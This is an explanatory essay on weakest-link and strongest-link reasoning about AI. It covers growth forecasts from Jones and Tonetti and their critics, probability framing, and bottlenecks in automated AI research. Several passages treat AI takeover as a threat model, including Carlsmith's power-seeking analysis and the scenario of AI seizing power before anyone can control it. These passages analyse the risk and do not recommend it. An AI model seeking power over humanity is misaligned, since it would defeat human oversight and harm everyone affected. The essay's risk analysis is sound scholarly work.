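# Weakest-link and strongest-link reasoning about the risks and benefits of AI

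## Weakest-link and strongest-link structures

Some outcomes require every one of several conditions to hold, while others require only one of them. Arguments about the future of artificial intelligence use both patterns. Economists who expect AI to raise growth only gradually point out that an economy needs many tasks done and that the slow ones hold back the rest. People who doubt there will be an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity against its will, list the things that would all have to happen first. People who expect disaster tend to list the ways it could happen, any one of which would be enough.

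People sometimes combine these patterns in odd ways. One person might think AI cannot transform the economy soon, because people must first fix every slow step in production, yet fear that AI could soon seize power. Another might expect rapid abundance but think a takeover is unlikely, because too many things would have to go right for the AI. Each requires every step to succeed for one outcome but seems to forget that requirement for the other, which raises the question of whether either person is inconsistent.

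Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between AI researchers' growth forecasts and economists' much lower ones largely to bottlenecks, which economists treat as serious constraints. A bottleneck is a part whose shortage limits total output however plentiful the other parts are. Jones (2026), in the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that "weak links" will slow the benefits of AI and may speed up its risks, which is close to the first person's pair of views.

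### Amounts: the minimum and the maximum

Take a result that depends on n parts, where part i supplies an amount xᵢ. In a weakest-link structure the result is min(x₁, …, xₙ), so the worst part limits the whole. In a strongest-link structure it is max(x₁, …, xₙ), and the best part decides. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates both with the defence of a city. If one wall protects the city and its height varies, the lowest point matters. If the city has several walls, only the highest matters. (Varian's other case is the sum, which fits a wall whose strength depends on the total work of its builders.)

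The two structures differ in where extra effort helps. If a single wall has sections of 3, 8 and 9 metres, raising the tallest to 20 metres achieves nothing, while raising the shortest to 5 lifts the whole defence to 5. If these are instead three separate walls, work on the 3-metre wall is wasted unless it ends up above 9. Lengthening a wall adds places where it might be low, whereas building more walls gives a city more chances of a high one. Similarly, Varian finds that adding people makes a weakest-link computer system less reliable when it depends on their effort and they differ in how burdensome they find it.

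The economist Jack Hirshleifer coined the terms "weakest-link" and "best-shot" (here called strongest-link) in 1983, according to Kovenock and Roberson's *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (2010). He was writing about public goods, such as flood defences, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay. Economists had usually taken the amount of such a good to be the sum of what people contribute, which gives each person a reason to shirk and rely on the others. People have less reason to shirk in the weakest-link case, where the smallest contribution sets the amount, because anyone who gives less than the rest reduces what everyone gets, including themselves. They have more reason to shirk when the largest contribution sets the amount, as in the strongest-link case, because one good contribution is enough and each person would rather someone else made it.

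### Events: multiplying successes and multiplying failures

An event either happens or it doesn't, so here the structure governs a probability. If an event needs steps A₁ to Aₙ, then

P(all) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₙ given all the earlier steps).

Writers on risk call this structure conjunctive, and an estimate that multiplies the probabilities of the steps is called a stage decomposition. If a plan has ten steps, and each has a 0.9 probability of succeeding given that the earlier ones did, the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. It would fail about two times in three even though no single step looks doubtful.

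In a strongest-link structure, which the same writers call disjunctive, the easy thing to compute is the chance that everything fails:

P(at least one) = 1 − P(R₁ fails) × P(R₂ fails given that R₁ failed) × …

Each R is a route, one complete way of reaching the outcome. If there are five independent routes, each unlikely to succeed on its own with a probability of 0.2, the probability that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The probability of the outcome is therefore about 0.67.

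The answer in the second example depends on the five routes being independent. If a common cause made them all succeed or fail together, the answer would drop to 0.2, the same as for a single route. The chain formula doesn't require independence, but each step's probability must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Someone who judges ten steps separately, gives each 0.9 and multiplies has made a mistake if a common cause settles them all, because the right answer would then be 0.9. These are the limiting cases. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, states the general rule that a conjunctive disaster is never more probable than any of its conditions and a disjunctive one is never less probable than any of its conditions.

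*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production by multiplying workers' skills. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because it launched at a temperature that made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. In Kremer's model, a product requires n tasks, and a worker's skill, q, is the average share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task. For a given number of tasks and amount of capital, expected output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. The formula treats a 5 percent chance of ruining the product completely the same as a certain loss of 5 percent of its value, because both give a q of 0.95.

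With ten tasks, a firm whose workers all have a q of 0.95 keeps about 60 percent of the full value, while a firm whose workers all have a q of 0.90 keeps about 35 percent. A small gap in skill thus produces a large gap in output, which Kremer offers as one reason why incomes differ so much between rich and poor countries. In the model, quantity also cannot make up for quality within a single chain, so a restaurant cannot replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

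### The same claim from the other side

De Morgan's laws, from elementary logic, connect the two structures. "Not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", and "not (A or B)" is the same as "(not A) and (not B)". So anyone who claims that an event requires several conditions also claims that the failure of any one would prevent it. The ten-step plan succeeds with probability 0.35, so it fails with probability 0.65, and its failure is a strongest-link event because any of the ten steps can cause it. The five routes to disaster can likewise be described as five barriers, each of which holds with probability 0.8, and all of which must hold to prevent the disaster.

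Jones's remark about risk is an example of this. If an economy needs every link to work, damage to one link can be very costly, and Jones gives the example of a bad actor who uses an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system. Kovenock and Roberson build the same reversal into a model of attack and defence, in which the attacker needs to win only one target when the defender must hold them all.

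Restating a claim in this way doesn't change its probability if the calculation is done correctly, but it can considerably change how likely the claim seems. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment by Bar-Hillel in which people chose which of two events to bet on. The experiment used three events: drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red (probability 0.50); drawing red seven times in a row, putting the marble back each time, from a bag that was 90 percent red (0.48); and drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10 percent red (0.52). A significant majority preferred seven in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to "at least once", choosing the less likely event both times.

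The chance of losing one seven-draw bet equals the chance of winning the other, because missing red every time in the last bag means drawing white seven times in a row from a bag that is 90 percent white, which has a probability of 0.48. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people misjudge these bets because they start from the probability of a single draw and adjust too little. They expected the same habit to make people too optimistic about plans, where everything must go right, and too relaxed about complex systems such as nuclear reactors, where any of many essential parts can fail. Unaided intuition errs in this way, but someone who writes down a probability for each stage can err in the opposite direction, a mistake that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy.

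Before any evidence comes in, an advocate can therefore make takeover sound unlikely by breaking it into the steps it requires, or make safety sound unlikely by breaking it into the safeguards it requires. "Takeover needs six things" is equivalent to "any one of six failures prevents takeover", but not to "safety needs six things", which is a different claim about the world and needs its own support.

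The EA Forum entry compares two well-known treatments of AI risk. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report models existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI as requiring six conditions to all be true. Nate Soares, in a 2022 post, models the risk from artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with abilities as broad as a person's) as several conditions, any one of which can cause catastrophe. De Morgan's law cannot reconcile the two models, because both list conditions for catastrophe, not for avoiding it.

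They may still be less opposed than they look because, as the entry adds, both kinds of model simplify. Suppose a disaster occurs if C₁ and C₂ both hold, or if C₃ holds. If C₁ and C₂ each have a probability of 0.5, C₃ has a probability of 0.1, and all three are independent, the two-step route has a probability of 0.25 and the disaster has a probability of 1 − 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.33. Now suppose there is also an unavoidable condition, one that every route requires, which is independent of the others and has a probability of 0.3. The probability of disaster falls to about 0.10, and adding more routes that require the same condition cannot raise it above 0.3. Repetition, by contrast, raises the probability of success. Three independent attempts at the ten-step plan have a 0.72 chance of at least one success, although each attempt has only a 0.35 chance.

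### Between the extremes

Real production rarely follows a strict minimum, because most inputs can substitute for one another to some degree. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution (σ). Dutt's *How to AI?* describes it for general readers as how easily more of one input can compensate when another runs short.

Left and right shoes are at one end of the scale, where σ is 0, because a spare left shoe is useless without a right one. Two identical brands of petrol are at the other end, where σ is infinite, because only the total in the tank matters. A café's workers and equipment fall in between. A second espresso machine lets the same two baristas serve customers faster, and a better grinder saves them a little more time, but a tenth machine stands idle because somebody still has to take the orders and carry the cups. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the price of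 equipment, and the café responds by using 5 percent more equipment per worker, σ is 0.5.

If the elasticity of substitution between inputs, σ, is above 1, enough of one input can make up for having none of another, but if σ is below 1, every input is essential. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) presents a growth model in which the inputs are tasks and σ is below 1. In this model, even with infinite output of every task but one, total output can be no larger than the output of that one. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links and credit the idea to Kremer, among others. Jones points out that a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because a human still has to decide which matrix to invert. But the model also treats machines and people as perfect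 substitutes within any given task. The scarcity therefore lies in the task, and human labour is scarce only where machines cannot yet do the task more cheaply.

This scale does not reach the strongest-link structure, because even perfect substitutes add up, whereas under a maximum only the best part contributes. High substitutability does come closer to that structure, however. In an earlier paper, *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, Charles Jones combined inputs that are complements in production with goods that are easily substituted in consumption. In his model, trouble at one point in a production chain can cut output substantially, yet GDP depends disproportionately on the highest levels of productivity. Because an economy can have both features at once, asking whether it is weakest-link is too coarse a question to have a useful answer.

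### Amounts, events and arguments

People use the phrase "weakest link" for limits on an amount, the probability of an event and the strength of an argument, and can easily switch between these meanings without noticing.

A limit on an amount can apply even when nothing is uncertain. If building permits take two years, cheap design software will not produce houses sooner, but issuing permits slightly faster will get them built slightly sooner. A plan's success, by contrast, is an event that either happens or doesn't, so a 35 percent chance of success does not mean achieving 35 percent of the goal. That chance also depends on every step, whereas a wall is only as effective as its lowest section. Making any one of the ten steps certain raises the plan's chance of success from 0.35 to 0.39.

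In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce urged philosophers to support a conclusion with many separate arguments, like the slender fibres of a cable, rather than with a chain of reasoning that is no stronger than its weakest link. An argument that needs several premises is such a chain, but its conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. Suppose a valid argument has three independent premises, each with a probability of 0.8. The premises are all true with probability 0.51, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.51, since it might hold for some other reason. If an event needs three such steps, however, the probability of the event itself is 0.51. A critic who finds a bad premise in an argument for AI takeover has therefore weakened the argument, but has not necessarily found a missing step in the takeover.

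An argument can have a different structure from the event it describes. "Five independent routes lead to disaster, each with a probability of 0.2" describes a strongest-link event, because any one route is enough. But the argument for that claim has a weakest-link structure, because it holds only if the routes exist, the estimates are about right, and the routes are independent.

The two people in the puzzle don't contradict themselves merely by using different structures for growth and takeover. Growth is an amount, takeover is an event, and a structure belongs to a particular outcome rather than to AI in general. But the first person still has to explain why the slow steps that hold back an economy would not also hold back an AI trying to seize power, which might need some of the same factories and electricity. The second has to explain why systems able to clear every bottleneck in production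 would fail to clear the ones on the way to power. Either may have a good answer. Their reasoning is inconsistent if they treat the same obstacle, such as the time it takes to build robots, as binding in one forecast and as a detail in the other, without a difference in the outcome, the timescale or the effort behind it that explains the change.

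## Weak links in production and the forecast of slow growth

Economists have predicted slow growth from AI both because of weak links in production and because they expect AI to be able to do relatively little work. In May 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated that over ten years AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66 percent. He used Hulten's theorem, multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on those tasks (Liang 2026, *谁想体验一把集体失业？*). For example, if AI affected tasks worth 5 percent of GDP and made them 13 percent cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.65 percent.

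That estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because it depends on a 2024 judgement about how few tasks AI could take on by 2034. Economists disputed it even then. According to Jones and Tonetti, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and calculated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, compared with less than 0.1 in Acemoglu's estimate.

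The weak-link argument could still hold after much more progress in AI, because it is compatible with machines becoming extremely good at most tasks. Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang made it for general readers in a 2023 essay in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, had already modelled AI as the latest stage of at least 200 years of automation. Jones and Tonetti build on that model and fit theirs to US data since 1950. They have revised their numbers several times, so the figures below come from the draft of March 29, 2026, unless another date is given. They issued a newer version through the National Bureau of Economic Research on November 23, 2026.

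### Tasks, people and machines

In the model, output (Y) depends on how much of each task (Yᵢ) the economy gets done:

Y = Z × (sum over all tasks of αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below 1.

Here αᵢ is the importance of task i, and Z covers everything else that raises productivity, such as better products. Because σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. A task that becomes infinitely plentiful therefore adds zero to the sum, and the scarce tasks make up most of it.

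Suppose there are two equally important tasks and σ is 0.5. Without constants, the formula becomes 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂. If people do 2 units of each task, output is 1. Doing ten times as much of the first task raises output to about 1.8, and doing an unlimited amount raises it to 2, the quantity of the second task.

A firm automates a task, switching from people to machines, when the two cost the same, so it gains nothing at that moment. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people and the task therefore gets cheaper more quickly than it did before.

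Growth in total factor productivity is then the sum of two parts. The first is a baseline, made up of people's improvement at tasks and the miscellaneous sources in Z. The second is capital's share of income multiplied by how much faster machines improve than people do. For US private business since 1950, Jones and Tonetti put the baseline at no more than −0.1 percent a year, capital's average share at 0.35, and the gap between machines and people at no less than 3.6 percentage points a year. These figures give −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year, which matches the measured growth rate.

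Jones and Tonetti also calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income, which was in fact 42 percent in 2023, would have fallen to almost nothing, and further improvements in machines would then have added little to productivity.

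### What free software would be worth

The same formula gives the effect of making part of the economy infinitely productive. Take a group of tasks that currently accounts for a share s of GDP. In competitive markets, a group's share of GDP equals its share of the sum in the formula. Infinite productivity reduces the group's part of the sum to zero and leaves 1−s of the total. Output is the sum raised to the power σ/(σ−1), so

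new output ÷ old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that, or one third of GDP, goes to cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do.

| σ | Free software (s = 2%) | Free cognitive work (s = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | output × 1.009 | output × 1.19 |
| 0.5 | output × 1.02 | output × 1.50 |
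| 0.75 | output × 1.06 | output × 3.38 |

The choice of σ hardly matters for software, where the gain is between 1 and 6 percent of GDP in every case, but the gain from cognitive work depends mostly on σ. At Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3, unlimited free cognitive work makes the economy 19 percent larger (printed as 18 in their draft), about the same as nine years of ordinary 2 percent growth. At 0.75 the economy more than triples, at 0.9 it grows 38-fold, and at 1 there is no limit.

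It is also unclear which assumptions the figure rests on. Jones used it again in an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026. But according to Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary by the journal's managing editor, the article gives 19 percent as the gain from replacing half of all economic inputs, not a third. For half of all inputs, the formula yields an output gain of 19 percent if σ is 0.2 and 35 percent if σ is 0.3.

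Another reason to treat 19 percent as a low estimate of what free cognitive work could do is that the calculation holds everything else constant, including the amount of labour in the remaining tasks. It therefore treats the displaced workers as if they stopped working. In the model, there are as many of them as there are workers in all the other human tasks. If they all moved into those tasks and did them as well as the existing workers, labour there would double and output would rise by about 48 percent at the same σ of 0.3. In practice, not all accountants would make good electricians, so the true gain for a given σ probably lies between these two cases.

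### Two simulations

These calculations fix in advance which tasks machines take over. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation spreads by itself. More output pays for more research, research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. Jones and Tonetti keep σ at 0.3 and run the simulation with two speeds of machine improvement.

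The slower version assumes that AI continues the historical trend, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060 incomes are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant.

The faster version assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Under that assumption, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need human labour.

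Jones and Tonetti see these as two extremes and expect reality to be a mix of them. The fast version already fits recent years badly because it starts at 4.2 percent growth in 2020, about twice the usual US rate. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper largely completed in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on overall productivity growth still appeared small. This is evidence against the fast version's starting point, but not against a later acceleration, which both versions predict.

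The results have also changed between drafts. Jones and Tonetti projected incomes 19 percent above trend by 2060 in January, and 13 percent above trend in their March draft. In slides he presented on May 1, Jones put the figure at 15 percent and raised growth in the fast version to 13 percent by 2040. The slow version stays slow throughout, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

One number in the model, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ, determines whether growth eventually settles down or explodes. It measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. If Φ is below 1, growth approaches a steady rate of Φn/(1−Φ), where n is the growth rate of the population. If Φ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating until income becomes infinite. They approximate it as

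Φ ≈ (annual improvement in people + x/(1−σ)) ÷ annual growth of GDP,

where x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With people improving by 0.5 percent a year, x at 1.7 percent and GDP growth at 3 percent, Φ is just under 1. With x at 4 percent, as in the computer industry, it is about 2.

The historical case is very close to the dividing line. The full model gives it a Φ of 0.95, which implies that growth eventually approaches 19 percent a year, but only after a very long time. If σ were 0.5 and the other inputs to the approximation stayed the same, Φ would be 1.3 and growth would eventually explode even in the slow version. If x were half as large, Φ would be below 0.6 and long-run growth would be under 1.5 percent. The slow version therefore mainly supports a claim about the next few decades and provides little evidence about long-run growth.

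### Why the last few tasks decide the outcome

Suppose machines become infinitely productive at 95 percent of tasks, all of equal weight, while people keep doing the rest as before. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, output rises 3.6-fold. The gain is 7.2-fold if the automated share is 99 percent, and about 19-fold if it is 99.9 percent. At 100 percent the gain has no limit, so most of the possible gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

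Growth rates follow a similar pattern, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. In the 1960s William Baumol and William Bowen observed that a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to perform as when it was written. Musicians' wages still have to rise roughly in line with wages elsewhere, or they will leave for other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods, whose makers have become far more productive. If people keep buying services that improve slowly, those services take up a growing share of spending, and the growth rate of the whole economy falls towards theirs.

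Jones and Tonetti's simulations can end in three ways. If machines can never do some small share of tasks, such as 3 percent, almost all income eventually goes to the people doing them, and growth falls to the rate at which people improve, which is 0.5 percent a year in the simulations. If machines can do every task by some finite date, output then depends only on machines and growth explodes. In the intermediate case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and the result depends on Φ. The three outcomes look the same for the next 75 years in the slow version of the simulations, but visibly differ by 2060 in the fast version.

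Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may go on doing some tasks for several decades, such as helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Their model does not predict how long any of these will last. To illustrate the possibilities, they set the share of tasks that machines can never do at 3 percent, zero or less than zero (which means machines can do everything with some margin). This assumption matters most for the very long run, but it has the least evidence behind it because past data cannot show which value is right.

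An infinite income also suggests that the model is incomplete. It includes only labour and machines, but AI cannot create more land or natural resources, as Conversable Economist points out. Such inputs could become the next bottleneck once labour stops being one.

### How good is the evidence that σ is low?

As evidence that tasks cannot easily replace one another, Jones and Tonetti cite the share of US business income that goes to computers as a return on investment. Computers have become vastly more powerful and cheaper, yet this share rose only from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and had fallen to 3.0 percent by the early 2020s. If tasks could easily replace one another, firms would have moved so much activity towards cheap computing that its share would have risen. The fall is stronger evidence because firms were also giving computers new tasks, which on its own would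 have increased the share.

Their other evidence comes from studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. One meta-analysis supports an average elasticity of 0.3, and two more recent studies find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these numbers as upper limits on σ. When machines get cheaper, firms can use more of them within the existing division of labour and can also give them tasks that people used to do. The estimates include both responses, while σ covers only substitution between tasks.

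This evidence makes a σ above 1 look unlikely, but it does not establish that σ is 0.3. At an upper limit of 0.7, free cognitive work could raise output by as much as 158 percent. Computers are also only one historical case, and their share of about 3 percent of income is weak evidence of how the economy would respond if every kind of cognitive work were free. Carollo and colleagues describe a sharp rise in data-centre investment, which may soon change the income data. A rising share would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that σ is higher than Jones and Tonetti think or that computers are taking over tasks faster.

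A more serious weakness is that Jones and Tonetti's measure of past automation relies on estimates from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. Official statistics do not record what fraction of tasks machines perform. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to work it out from the literature on each industry, but instead asked Deep Research to list the essential tasks in each sector and then estimate, decade by decade, how far machines had taken over each one. For private business, the estimates average about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

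Jones and Tonetti's robustness check shows how much their results depend on ChatGPT's estimates of automation. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the lower limit on the gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The upper limit on baseline growth rises from −0.1 percent to 1.1 percent, which is nearly all of the growth to be explained. In that case, fast-improving machines might have contributed very little. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how consistent the answers are, but repetition would not reveal an error that ChatGPT makes every time.

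Estimates of how much automation contributed to past growth vary accordingly. The January draft attributes essentially all productivity growth since 1950 to machines taking on new tasks, and the March draft attributes at least 87 percent. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation.

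### Do parameters from the past apply to AI?

Coey, who was responding to the January draft, asks whether its parameters will stay the same as AI improves. They come from more than 40 years of data, but most of the reasons to expect something unusual from AI have appeared in the last three to five. Coey suggests, for instance, that AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work, so that ideas lead more easily to further ideas. (Whether AI research has bottlenecks of its own is a separate question.)

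This objection is more persuasive for the rate of automation than for the elasticity σ. The elasticity describes how tasks relate to one another, whoever performs them, so better AI does not by itself raise it. A hospital with free software still needs nurses, whether a programmer or an AI wrote the software. The rate of automation describes what machines can do, which AI changes. Jones and Tonetti partly allow for this with their fast version, but they still base its speed on the past, using the computer industry from 1987 to 2017.

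Coey also notes that ideas in the model raise productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern. In reality, a task that holds back everything else commands a high price, and anyone who automates it can make a lot of money, so inventors should concentrate on bottlenecks. This is a good point, but the incentive is not new. Hospitals and builders have long had reasons to economise on expensive labour, and the historical record already includes whatever inventors achieved in response. The objection therefore changes the forecast only if AI makes inventors better at solving such problems.

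Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third input beside people and machines, with a stock that grows through its own investment. In some respects the model already includes them, because its machines are perfect substitutes for people in any task the machines can do. Adding digital workers would make a large difference if they could do the tasks that people still do, or if they could multiply much faster than ordinary equipment. It would change little if they were good only at tasks that computers already do cheaply.

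Coey's last objection is that better computers in the model only do other tasks around people and never make people better at human tasks. But a nurse with a good diagnostic assistant may be better at nursing, and if AI helped people in this way with the slowest tasks, those tasks would hold growth back less. Jones and Tonetti defend their low figure for human improvement by asking how much better today's graduates would be than those of 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer. That thought experiment excludes the kind of help Coey has in mind. They also chose their figure of 0.5 percent a year by introspection, to be consistent with low growth in the data, rather than measuring it directly. If it is too low, so is the growth they predict for an economy that always needs human labour.

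Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them, and that it "takes a model to beat a model". The objections show where the forecast could be wrong, but not how much faster growth would be if they are right.

### Can an economy drop a slow task?

In July 2026 the blog Bayesian Investor disputed another assumption, that production needs a fixed set of tasks. Sometimes people can get rid of a slow task by reorganising the work around it. Dockers used to load ships one crate or sack at a time. Shipping containers made most of that handling unnecessary, so nobody had to build a robot to do it.

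Jones and Tonetti's model can accommodate some changes of this kind, because they define tasks broadly and people can invent new procedures for performing them. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Similarly, the shipping container is a better procedure for the broad task of moving cargo from ship to shore, although it eliminates the narrower task of lifting each sack.

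However, this measure of automation leaves out tasks that disappeared. The ChatGPT prompt for the car industry covered only tasks that people performed in 1950 and that car production still requires today. A task that manufacturers made unnecessary in 1970 by redesigning the process would not be on the list. The data can therefore show machines taking over a slow task, but not a firm finding a way to do without it. If firms often removed bottlenecks this way, the measured rate of automation would understate how quickly they did so.

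Bayesian Investor expects that machines may never take over some work, perhaps dementia care or sport, but that expanding "Elon Musk's empire" will not require this work. That may well be true of a company that makes rockets and robots, but it is less true of GDP, which counts whatever people buy. Families will still want care for their relatives and may spend more on it as they grow richer. An economy that dropped such a service would lose part of its output, because customers want the service for its own sake, whereas a producer can drop a task that is only a means to something else.

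Whether a slow task is a bottleneck therefore depends on the goal. Dementia care, for example, could limit GDP growth without limiting the growth of a robot industry.

### How soon will machines take over the rest?

Bayesian Investor and Jones disagree most about timing. The blogger quotes the 13 percent growth by 2040 in Jones's fast version and predicts at least 30 percent. The blogger expects robots to do general labour as well as a typical person around the end of this decade, and AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of Jones and Tonetti's hard-to-automate tasks growth requires. The blogger argues that the model itself should produce the higher forecast under these assumptions.

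The argument is that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another. Earlier machines took over tasks one by one, but a general-purpose learner could take over many of the remaining tasks at about the same time, because general learning ability would be a common cause of success across them. The data in Jones and Tonetti's paper end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this.

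The blog's main evidence is the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, an independent evaluator of AI. Those tasks are mostly software work, and the claim that the trend extends to physical work is an extrapolation. Bayesian Investor replies that robots now have software with learning abilities comparable to people's, and that the remaining work is mostly ordinary hardware engineering. Jones uses self-driving cars to warn that a successful demonstration can come long before the economy changes. More than 20 years have passed since driverless cars completed a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005. But driving is only one task, and engineers spent much of that time without today's general-purpose AI, so the example does not establish how quickly AI will automate the next task.

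Bayesian Investor also claims that σ ceases to matter once human labour is no longer the weak link. That goes too far, because the formula applies to any scarce input. If robots could do all human work but electricity remained scarce, σ would determine how far robots could make up for the shortage. Bayesian Investor expects limits on energy to constrain growth after 2030. General-purpose robots would remove the particular weak link that produces Jones and Tonetti's forecast of slow growth.

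Some economists accept rapid progress in AI and still doubt that it will bring explosive growth soon. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, say that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way. They nevertheless consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, which would roughly double incomes in 15 years. In their view, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

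- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap.
- Customers can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research and so causes explosive technological progress.

Baumol's cost disease is a reason to doubt the condition about spending, because people who can get software for almost nothing may spend the money they save on more care, land and live entertainment. The list has a weakest-link structure, but its conditions are not independent. AI good enough to automate most work would probably also be good at research, so doubts about those two conditions should not count as separate reasons for pessimism. Moll and Imas do not multiply probabilities here, and they call their uncertainty enormous.

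They have also bet money that real US GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. Bayesian Investor's forecast of 30 percent growth could still be right if they win, because it is for 2040. Growth high enough to lose them the bet would be strong evidence against the slow version of Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth is still barely above 2 percent in 2040.

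## Whether AI research has bottlenecks of its own

Moll and Imas's last condition for double-digit growth, that AI automates research, also affects the risk of an AI takeover. If AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems, they could automate the economy's remaining slow tasks years earlier. They could also become able to seize power before anyone has learned to control them. Both developments would take longer if something other than labour holds AI research back.

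### From better models to better algorithms

AI companies make their models more capable partly by using more computing power (compute) and partly by finding better algorithms, the methods for training and running a model. Better algorithms produce a more capable model with the same compute. A more capable model can do more of the research, and the extra research leads to still better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version of this loop, in which AI already does all AI research. Better algorithms then let a company run more AI researchers on the computers it already has.

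A loop like this does not have to speed up, because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. In agriculture and semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps getting faster even when the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. The software loop can do this on its own if

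(return to research effort) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithms) > 1.

Each term is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Because the terms multiply, any term close to zero stops the loop, however large the others are.

Human judgement could be a bottleneck, because AI agents might write all the code and still lack the "taste" to choose which ideas to try. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, tested its AI's research decisions against those of its staff. Claude Mythos Preview beat the human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. If that comparison is representative, this bottleneck is shrinking.

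Data could be another bottleneck. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data, such as better filtering of the text that models learn from. Filtering can only help so much, because a company can remove the same bad text only once. But AI may be able to produce much of the data for later stages of training, and better algorithms may get more out of the data a company already has.

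AI may also improve only some of the algorithms. Suppose that running a model requires two processes, and AI research keeps reducing the cost of one. The total cost can never fall below the cost of the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the neglected part accounts for most of the cost.

The most disputed input is compute for experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, and testing AI algorithms takes the same scarce chips as other AI work.

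### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Adding many more AI researchers could speed up progress on existing computers if careful thought can replace some experiments, but if every idea needs a large test run, most of them would be waiting for a machine. The elasticity of substitution (σ), which Jones and Tonetti apply to tasks in the economy, can also describe how easily research labour and research compute substitute for each other.

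Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what σ implies when AI can do everything a human researcher does but the stock of chips is fixed. If σ is below 1, compute limits research effort, no matter how many AI researchers there are. Progress could then explode only if each advance made the next one so much easier to find that a fixed team of humans would eventually have caused an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, progress explodes as long as the growing research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

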